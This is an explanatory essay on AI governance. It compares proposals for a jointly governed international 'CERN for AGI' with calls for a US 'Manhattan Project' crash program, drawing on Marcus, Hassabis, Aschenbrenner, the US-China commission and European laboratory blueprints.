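# A "CERN for AGI" versus a Manhattan Project for AGI

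## The two historical models and the calls for a CERN for AI, 2017 to early 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several companies are trying to build one, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about whether companies should be doing it. The usual alternatives are modeled on two scientific programs of the twentieth century. A "CERN for AGI" would be a laboratory for advanced AI that several countries fund and govern jointly, modeled on the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which many countries own together. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a crash program in which one state spends heavily to build AGI as fast as it can, probably in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

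AGI is compared to a weapon because it might lead to superintelligence, and the first state to get there might dominate the others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task, and gives two reasons to think AGI would lead to it. First, computers already have speed and memory that people lack, so a machine with only a high-school grasp of English could memorise all of Wikipedia. Second, an AGI might improve its own design, and the improved version might do the same, in a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

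### What CERN and the Manhattan Project were

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and its membership has since roughly doubled. Each member pays in proportion to its national income and has one vote on the Council, which sets the program and the budget. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. CERN employs about 2,500 people, but more than ten thousand physicists use its machines, most of them employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. According to Levin and Maas, the largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took about ten years to build at an average of about $475 million a year, and its full operating costs are over $1 billion a year.

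The Manhattan Project began in 1942 under the US Army. General Leslie Groves commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Britain and Canada took part, but it remained an American project. President Roosevelt and a few advisers made the policy, and most of Congress knew nothing of it. The government published an account of the physics only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and even then it withheld the design of the bomb. At its height the project took about 0.4% of US GDP, which Levin and Maas equate to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

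CERN and the Manhattan Project differ enormously in scale, but their difference in purpose matters more here. CERN's members share the cost of research that none of them is trying to use against the others, and anyone may read the results. The Manhattan Project was created to give one side in a war a weapon before its enemy had one.

### Marcus and the machine that reads

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, argued for the CERN model in a July 2017 New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He thought AI had stalled. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks to find statistical patterns in data, was very good at what he called "bottom-up" knowledge, the raw information of the senses, such as which patterns of pixels are golden retrievers and which are Labradors. But he said it had no "top-down" knowledge, a model of the world and how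 it works. He illustrated this kind of knowledge with his three-year-old daughter, who had just discovered that she could leave a chair by sliding backward through the gap between the seat and the back. She had seen nobody do it and needed no practice, presumably because she had some theory of how bodies pass through openings. Marcus wanted a new paradigm that put the two kinds of knowledge on an equal footing.

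Marcus doubted that either university or corporate research would produce a machine that could read. In his view, university laboratories were too small, because the task required advances in parsing sentences, connecting their content to other knowledge and inferring what a writer leaves unsaid, each a lifetime's work for a single laboratory. Google and Facebook had the money, but the pressure to deliver quarterly results led them to focus on narrow problems such as placing advertisements and screening videos. OpenAI, then the largest "open" effort in AI, had about 50 staff, while CERN had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and routinely shared its findings. Marcus therefore proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good.

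In this argument, Marcus feared that AI would stay stuck, and that if it did advance, a privileged few would own it. He did not raise safety as a concern. He also wasn't proposing that countries take the last steps to AGI together, because he thought those steps were a long way off.

Corporate laboratories soon disproved half of his premise. Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, a few weeks before his article appeared. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told the video journalist Cleo Abram in about March 2026 that even optimists like him had expected language and abstract concepts to require one to three more breakthroughs, according to a Versolexis transcript. He said that transformers, with some reinforcement learning (training by reward) on top, turned out to be enough. Companies had built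 the reading machine using the technique that Marcus considered inadequate. His worry about ownership was much better founded, because the companies that built the strongest models also own them.

Marcus restated the idea a year before ChatGPT in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). He said some problems were too hard for individual investigators and not central enough to any business, and he asked what it would mean for society if Google worked out general intelligence and shared it with nobody. Other people had taken up his proposal but dropped the part he thought essential, a single shared mission. He now suggested language understanding for medicine, with a machine that would read a report of an experiment, check whether there was a control group, work out what the researchers had learned and combine it with other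 studies. He also admired CERN's cooperative culture, saying nobody could run the Large Hadron Collider with a staff who each put themselves first. He still thought the field was looking in the wrong place, and compared the transformer to a powerful streetlight under which everyone was searching for keys that lay somewhere else. The advances of the next few years came from transformers.

### When money buys speed

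Whether a big public program would reach AGI sooner depends on the state of the science when the money arrives, and Levin and Maas examine how anyone could judge that. They argue that if Washington had spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no weapon by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the task into pieces, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, that different teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas say that such a problem has a large "surface area". Progress on a problem with a small surface area depends on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, and hiring thousands more does little to speed it up. They call the stage at which a Manhattan-sized effort could deliver AGI within several years the "runway".

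Governments can misjudge how close they are to a technology. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, trying to build roughly what people now call AGI with a very primitive idea of what that would take.

To guard against such mistakes, Levin and Maas propose six signs that a field has reached the runway:

- Researchers can list sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
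- They can estimate how performance rises with computing power, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on things money can buy than on rare talent.
- Several approaches to each bottleneck are available at once.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories and governments change their behaviour, for instance by suddenly seeking far larger budgets.

Marcus's 2017 project does poorly by these signs. He could name three sub-problems that separate teams could have worked on in parallel, but he also held that the field lacked the paradigm that would join them up, and money does not reliably close that kind of gap. No one could have predicted how much another billion dollars would improve machine reading. Marcus admired CERN for its tightly defined projects, such as the search for the Higgs boson, where theorists had predicted the particle and engineers knew what sort of machine might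 find it. Machine reading had no such specification. His medical version came closer, since a doctor can check whether a program has found the control group. However, the test is meant for crash programs, and an open institute for basic research can wait for a theory in a way that a wartime project cannot.

The approach he rejected scores far better. Levin and Maas allowed in 2020 that AI might already be on the runway, if AGI required only making systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 larger. They thought it more likely that basic discoveries were still missing, and their best evidence was how little companies were spending. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. No AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, though five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that these companies would surely have invested more if anyone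 had made a convincing case. By 2026 Hassabis, in the conversation that Versolexis transcribed, mentioned in passing the tens of billions going into training. That spending, at least, now suggests that AI is on the runway. Levin and Maas did not foresee that companies would pay for it, because they had assumed that the private sector could not afford a Manhattan-scale effort.

Any plan for a CERN for AGI has to answer Levin and Maas's political argument. While AGI looks distant, a government gives up little by cooperating. Once it believes that it could build AGI quickly, it will assume that its rivals could too, and it has reason to start before they do, even if it never wanted AGI for aggressive ends. Levin and Maas call this a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If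 they are right, countries will most easily agree on a joint laboratory when AGI is too far away for the laboratory to matter much.

### Hassabis and the "final steps"

Hassabis wants the cooperation at exactly the moment when it is difficult. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and led it until August 2026, when Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that AGI means all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and that others had watered the term down, sometimes to raise money. His test for AGI is whether an AI could have arrived at general relativity from the information Einstein had.

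Hassabis's idea at first drew more on the Manhattan Project than on CERN. Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, says he imagined a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby calls this a mixture of the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and the space station of the science-fiction hero Ender Wiggin. The plan assumed that a single project had the best chance of making AI safe. It required the best researchers to work on one team, and the founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that prospect. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans.

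By 2024 Hassabis was using the other model, CERN. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast that year that he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the last few years before AGI, for the sake of safety. During 2025 he spoke more about cooperation in general. At the Paris AI summit in February, in an interview reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he said that rules had to be international or nations would compete, and that governments, companies, academics and civil society all had to be involved. Axios noted that he had no specific recipe for this. In April he told Perrigo that the question of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers kept him awake, with the final steps perhaps five to ten years off. By June he was calling such cooperation essential but hard to achieve in the geopolitics of the day, according to an Agence France-Presse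 report, ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

Hassabis gave a fuller account at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. He said he thought he would. He then described an international equivalent of CERN where the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the reply from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with the technologists to settle what society wants from AGI and how to use it for everyone's benefit. He did not say which countries would belong, who would pay or who would control the finished system, though other people have drafted detailed designs that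 address these questions.

Hassabis borrows CERN's pooling of scientists and its slow, careful method, but its practice of publishing results fits his purposes badly. He told Axios in Paris that open science speeds up progress but that the spread of open-source AI makes it harder to keep bad actors from misusing the technology, and he told Perrigo that these actors included rogue nations. A laboratory that took those worries seriously would have to keep some of its most important work secret.

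According to the Versolexis transcript, he told Abram that a CERN-like effort, in which scientists made sure they understood each step on the way to AGI, might take a decade or even two longer. He said people would not have to wait that long for the benefits, because researchers could meanwhile build many narrow systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and use them to look for medicines, materials and energy sources. He also credited the commercial race with quicker progress, a public that was gradually getting used to AI, and millions of users who exposed faults that in-house testing missed. The race was not the path he had dreamed of, he said, but he was "a pragmatic engineer" as well as a scientist and had to deal with the world as he found it.

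Hassabis himself said at Davos that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. The joint laboratory faces the same difficulty. If a major AI power stayed outside and kept going, the members would have to choose between working carefully and keeping their lead, and the project could end up as another competitor in the race. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that at a London event in April 2026, Hassabis described himself as only one actor, alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories.

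Online, AI safety advocates had applauded the promise of a conditional pause, but Wright called it an easy thing to say, since nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon. He did not dismiss Hassabis's point about international cooperation, but his criticism of the pause largely applies to the CERN proposal too. A laboratory head who offers to join a body that does not exist earns goodwill and can keep competing in the meantime.

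Mallaby's account suggests that Hassabis wanted a single joint project before the race he regrets had begun. He also volunteered that his plan might delay AGI by twenty years, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted applause. According to an unsigned summary of the Davos interview on the website Stellar Moments, he pointed to cooperation among the heads of the leading laboratories as a fallback, said he was on good terms with most of them, and cited work with Anthropic on safety and security. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that he would give anything up, because he did not name a step in any of these interviews that Google would take before its rivals did.

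It is also debatable how much geopolitics excuses. The LessWrong *Book review* points out that states more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have signed nuclear non-proliferation treaties, and that in much of Mallaby's own evidence, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. If so, the first agreement to seek was one among a few American and British executives, which didn't require a treaty. Hassabis himself later settled for a less international plan. In July 2026 he published a proposal for an industry-funded body answerable to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

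## The case for an American crash program, 2024

The best-known argument for a Manhattan Project for AGI is *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that spring after about a year at the company, according to Fortune (2025). The essay went viral, and he used it to launch a hedge fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought it plausible that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of them, he argued, would then automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. He did not believe the US government would leave such a technology to companies, and he called the government effort that would replace them "The Project".

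### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that he is mainly making a prediction. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he writes that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone likes it or not. He expects Washington to ignore the matter until something frightens it, perhaps an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories, and then to move very fast. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by 2028 at the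 latest, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

A reader could accept this forecast and still dread the outcome. Aschenbrenner gets from the forecast to his recommendation by arguing that if a government project is coming anyway, it should come early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and merge them into a working organisation. This argument concerns only timing, and he gives separate reasons for thinking the state would do better than the companies.

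He begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. His examples include superhuman hacking and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. AGI will have civilian uses, as nuclear physics did, but he classes it with the bomb, not the internet.

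Aschenbrenner concludes that somebody accountable must command superintelligence. He thinks the head of a company that had it could overthrow the government, and wouldn't even need the staff to cooperate, since AI would be doing most of their work. He also doesn't trust the companies to restrain themselves. He writes that their special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. The checks on government, such as courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, have a much longer record.

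Aschenbrenner relies most on the danger of theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that any private company could protect the weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Adequate protection would require vetting and constantly monitoring the researchers, making them work in sealed government facilities, limiting their freedom to leave, and physically defending the data centres. He says security alone is, in some sense, enough to make the government project necessary.

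On safety, Aschenbrenner imagines an official in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Tests of the newest system are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months might resolve the ambiguity, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares making such decisions to fighting a war, and thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for them. He admits he is not confident that a government would make them well, but he thinks competing start-ups would make them worse.

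Finally, he argues that the democracies need a clear lead over authoritarian states. They could use part of that lead to work on safety and the rest to stop countries such as North Korea from holding the world hostage with a superintelligence.

These grounds depend on one another, though the chapter presents them under separate headings. A government can delay for three months without losing its lead only if it is more than three months ahead, and it stays ahead only if nobody steals the weights. A large part of the case therefore depends on security. If companies could guard their weights with help from the intelligence services, without merging, there would be much less reason to want The Project. The argument about command would still apply, because even a well-guarded company answers to its chief executive.

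### A contractor, an alliance and an offer

Aschenbrenner pictures the Project as a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories. He does not expect literal nationalisation, though he does not rule it out. The Pentagon would work with the venture much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the laboratories would agree "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. Congress would approve the money, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, whereas most of Congress knew nothing of the atomic bomb project. Once the danger had passed, the companies would be free to sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

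In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since the United States has never let a private company possess an assembled nuclear weapon. If company staff train and run the system, they hold it in practice, and the problem of the powerful chief executive recurs in a different form. He leaves the details of the arrangement for later.

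Aschenbrenner also wants an inner circle of democracies to build superintelligence together, which people who quote his plan as a call for a purely American race tend to miss. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain would contribute DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would broaden the industrial base.

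All other countries, including non-democracies, would receive an offer modeled on the 1968 non-proliferation treaty and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against the countries that signed. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. Aschenbrenner writes in an earlier chapter that China would get its offer, including a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs, only "if and when it becomes clear" that the United States will win. He reasons that China's leaders would know by then that they had no other option.

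This is far from CERN's shared votes, civilian research and open publication. Aschenbrenner's inner circle would work in secret under American leadership, and the countries outside it would get benefits without any say in how the system was built. They would have to trust the promises of a coalition that could overpower them. His own precedent is not encouraging even for close allies, since Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research in 1946, three years after the Quebec Agreement. But his plan can start without China's consent, which Hassabis's joint laboratory cannot easily do.

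### The commission's recommendation

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. Five months after the essay, on November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which its 12 members had approved unanimously. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, but it cannot make policy.

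The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers would then have to fill the program's orders for items such as chips and gas turbines before any others.

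The commission's definition of the goal is confused. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, and adds in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is close to what Levin and Maas call superintelligence, and a machine could meet the first while falling well short of it. The people running a program with contracts and deadlines would need to know which standard they were aiming for.

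The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presents its evidence about China in a separate chapter of the report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners find that China is advancing rapidly in AI and developing it for drones, military decision-making and what they call cognitive warfare. They note that China built its own atomic bomb by 1964 through a national program, Project 596. But they describe its success in AI as mixed, and they judge that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They also list the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps, even though the report's first recommendation is a state-directed program.

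The recommendation includes no budget and does not specify how anyone would control an AGI, who would run the program or who would decide how to use the result. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. He thought it critical for the United States to be the first mover because everyone seemed to be heading for AGI. Aschenbrenner had argued that the state should take charge because companies could not be trusted with the dangers. The commission kept his idea of a race and most of his contracting model but dropped this argument.

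### What public money would add

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner compares AI investment with spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. By his figures, each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, which he finds surprisingly small. He expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of GDP.

A year later, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated what such a program could buy. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, assumed that the government would start the project, combine the private sector's computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Their figure for Apollo, 0.8% of GDP, is twice Aschenbrenner's and comes to about $244 billion a year.

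Berg and Ho started from the price of Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, which performed about 22 billion calculations per second for each dollar. They set aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chips would improve by 30% a year and that a training run would keep them 40% busy for 100 days. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would then pay for a run of about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. As a check, they used the trend in Nvidia's sales to estimate that a project controlling most of the AI chips in the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29. They settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known in July 2025. On existing trends, companies would reach that scale about two years later.

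Berg and Ho worry less about electricity than about time. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct it to the project. But very large training runs need a series of smaller experiments first, and more money does little to shorten that process. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier triggers for a crash program, could also cut off the supply of chips.

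Private spending has since overtaken that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, noted that the yearly investment committed to a single private venture, the Stargate data-centre project, roughly equalled Aschenbrenner's $100 billion. According to the technology blog Lightsource, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were on course for $775–800 billion of capital spending in 2026, about triple the 2024 figure, and Nvidia's finance chief cited a forecast of $1.3 trillion for 2027. At the 2026 rate, the five companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Apollo program about every five months. As a share of GDP, their spending is around six times that of the Manhattan Project at its height, though not all of the money goes into AI or stays in the United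 States.

So a shortage of money is no longer a good reason for a crash program. Another $244 billion a year would raise these five companies' spending by less than a third. The government could contribute more by pooling chips. Berg and Ho calculate that merging the country's computing resources would, by itself, give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and move progress forward by about a year. This would require legal authority more than funding. Their estimate leaves out the harm from taking chips away from rival laboratories and services that customers already use.

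The state could also offer protection. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the old model on these grounds. Scientists made the breakthroughs in the 1940s, but the Army built the secret towns, guarded them and ran the counterintelligence, and CSIS proposes that it do so again. This fits Aschenbrenner's strongest argument. But *America's Superintelligence Project*, which drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, warns that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

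### Was China racing?

When the commission published its recommendation, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics looked for evidence of this and found none. The report runs to almost 800 pages and mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for the size of the AI industry, which is a different aim from building AGI. In the same month as the report, Xi Jinping called for more dialogue on AI as a global challenge. The critics also noticed that the commission repeatedly referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

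The mistakes about products prove little, since a person can confuse two OpenAI models and still be right about geopolitics. A better reply is that public documents are poor evidence either way. A plan from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders concluded after ChatGPT, and a government that had decided to race might well keep that secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model good enough to show that the American lead could be short. By April 2026 Hassabis counted the Chinese laboratories among the main competitors.

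These facts show what Chinese companies can do, but they do not establish that Beijing has a secret crash program, and some American observers think it has chosen a different course. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits China with applying what it considers the real lessons of the Manhattan Project, which are to attend to talent and fund research steadily. If that is right, the United States does have a serious competitor, but a crash program would be an odd way to respond.

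The Manhattan Project began with a mistake of this kind. American scientists feared a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942 because his advisers thought a weapon would take three or four years and Germany needed the materials elsewhere. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the American effort therefore deterred nobody and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The Bulletin nevertheless concludes that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew about the German program. Defenders of an AGI project can make the same argument about China. The argument fits the commission less well, because it was writing in peacetime, had classified briefings, and believed the United States was ahead.

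### Bomb or electricity

Another group of critics accepts most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI but rejects his conclusion. They argue that electricity, steel, explosives and computers are also essential to war, yet the US government mainly buys them on the open market and keeps secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls almost the whole chain from enriched uranium to finished warhead. If an AI model is like electricity, an input that becomes useful when combined with private data and special tools, the Pentagon can guard its own applications and leave the laboratories alone.

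A related Lawfare article calls the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" a misguided inheritance from the Manhattan Project. It predicts that AGI will be a general-purpose technology whose benefits go to the country that adopts it most widely. A project that kept the best models in a secure facility for years would be a poor way to encourage adoption.

The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that a model can be stolen. A spy who copies its weights gets the product of a training run that may have cost billions and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who photographs a power station still has to build one. Training is the difficult stage, as enriching uranium was for the bomb, and states guard such stages. The comparison also weakens as models become able to carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers have less to add. But this reply supports only guarding weights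 and restricting chip exports. Aschenbrenner needs his argument about command to show that the government should merge the laboratories or decide what they build.

That argument borrows from the way the United States controls nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) questions how well the comparison works in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks. The article says the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others, with help from the commission and from Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks the analogy usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility, but fails to describe how AI causes harm. A president who launches a missile kills people directly within half an hour, while a company that releases a model gives millions of people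 a general capability, and the damage comes later, from what some of them do with it.

Aschenbrenner could answer that his Project would not release its most dangerous systems, so the difference counts in his favour. Gibbons's other observation is harder for him to answer. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it. For nuclear weapons, then, the chain of command that Aschenbrenner holds up as proven ends in one person. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can resist one, while no chief executive of an AI company faces anything comparable. That is a good reason to prefer public control to private control, but a weaker one for putting all of the country's most capable AI under one command, which would remove the rival laboratories that now limit what any one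 of them can do.

Criticism of the nuclear analogy does not necessarily favour an international laboratory. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), a podcast discussion between two nuclear-policy specialists, concludes that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's order of work than to Hassabis's. The historian Adam Tooze makes a more general criticism in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain, and tend to choose stories that turned out tolerably, such as a nuclear arms race that the great powers managed and the West won. Aschenbrenner's plan follows a similar story, in which America reaches AGI first, its rivals accept terms, and a treaty keeps the peace. He acknowledges how much luck the Cold War required, but his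 plan still depends on similar luck.

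## Competing designs and the argument over racing, 2023 to 2025

Hassabis called for an international laboratory to take the "final steps" to AGI without saying who would belong to it or what would happen to everyone outside it. Others had been answering those questions since 2023, but the institutions they describe differ so much that two governments could both endorse a "CERN for AI" and agree on almost nothing about what it should be.

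### Three laboratories with one name

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, order cloud companies to block such training runs, and withhold the best chips from countries that stayed out. They suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations, which is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 required on Berg and Ho's figures, so no company could have trained another model of that kind.

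Inside the consortium, researchers would first try to build models as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold. The United States and China could sponsor the treaty, other countries could join and share the benefits, and the site might be somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both. Hausenloy and his co-authors do not address whether governments would accept the ban.

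In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) present a joint laboratory as one of many ways governments could use control over chips, without committing to it. The laboratory could train the most powerful models or simply supply computing power to researchers. Two more modest versions are a "CERN for AI for Good", which would apply AI to problems such as clean energy and medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI. Neither needs to reach AGI first, so both could exist alongside AI companies.

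*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the International Center for Future Generations, offers a detailed blueprint for a European laboratory. It has practical relevance now that Europe has launched a laboratory, in December 2026. Under the blueprint, the founders would be the EU and its close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Much of the research would follow DARPA's method, in which a program director gets money and wide freedom to coordinate university and company teams on one ambitious problem for five to seven years. The laboratory would do sensitive work in-house, along with work that needs one team to stay together, such as training large models. The center rejects a treaty organisation, the original CERN's legal form, because it would take too long to set up. It prefers a type of EU public-private body, and one such body started work ten months after it was proposed.

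| Design | Members | Purpose | Openness | Bans rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs, ideally including the US and China | Build advanced AI slowly, with proof of safety | Secret, with vetted results | Yes, above a computing limit |
| Safety or public-good laboratory, from Sastry and colleagues | Unspecified, possibly including rivals | Control of AI, or uses such as medicine | Varies with the risk | No |
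| European plan, from the International Center for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European economy | Open by default, with a guarded tier | No |

The European plan is the only one of the three with a budget. *CERN for AI* (2024), the center's earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. Of that, €13 billion is for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for the network linking the chips, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. The rest covers energy and other operations. The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues expected to make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026.

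The plan would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly ten times the running cost of the Large Hadron Collider but less than 2% of what five American companies were on course to invest in 2026. Juijn and his co-authors wanted Europe to back several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI at once, because they thought companies were all copying one another and did not expect Europe to win by copying the Americans. That is a sensible use of a smaller budget, but it is hard to reconcile with the center's other ambition, that the laboratory should one day be able to advance the most powerful systems in the world.

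### What a secret CERN would keep

CERN can publish everything because its findings, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, can't be used to threaten other countries. A laboratory close to AGI would have to guard its model weights, so all three designs are less open than CERN, to differing degrees.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that customers in the member countries could use a model remotely while the weights stayed in the laboratory. They also suggest that a licensed company or agency in each country could instead hold a copy, though they call moving the weights securely an extremely challenging problem. The laboratory could publish an old model once better ones had overtaken it and the danger seemed low. The International Center for Future Generations proposes similar options, but with access tightening as models grow more dangerous. The laboratory would release its early models openly,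 license later ones to approved firms, and finally keep the weights and sell access.

The European laboratory would also have two tiers of physical and computer security, based on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Open research would get level 1 or 2, and sensitive research level 3 or 4. Level 4 should defeat the standard operations of the best state hackers, but only level 5 might defeat their top-priority operations, which are the ones Aschenbrenner worries about. Juijn and colleagues say the laboratory might need level 5 later, but the €31.5 billion version would not include it and so would be a poor place to keep an AGI.

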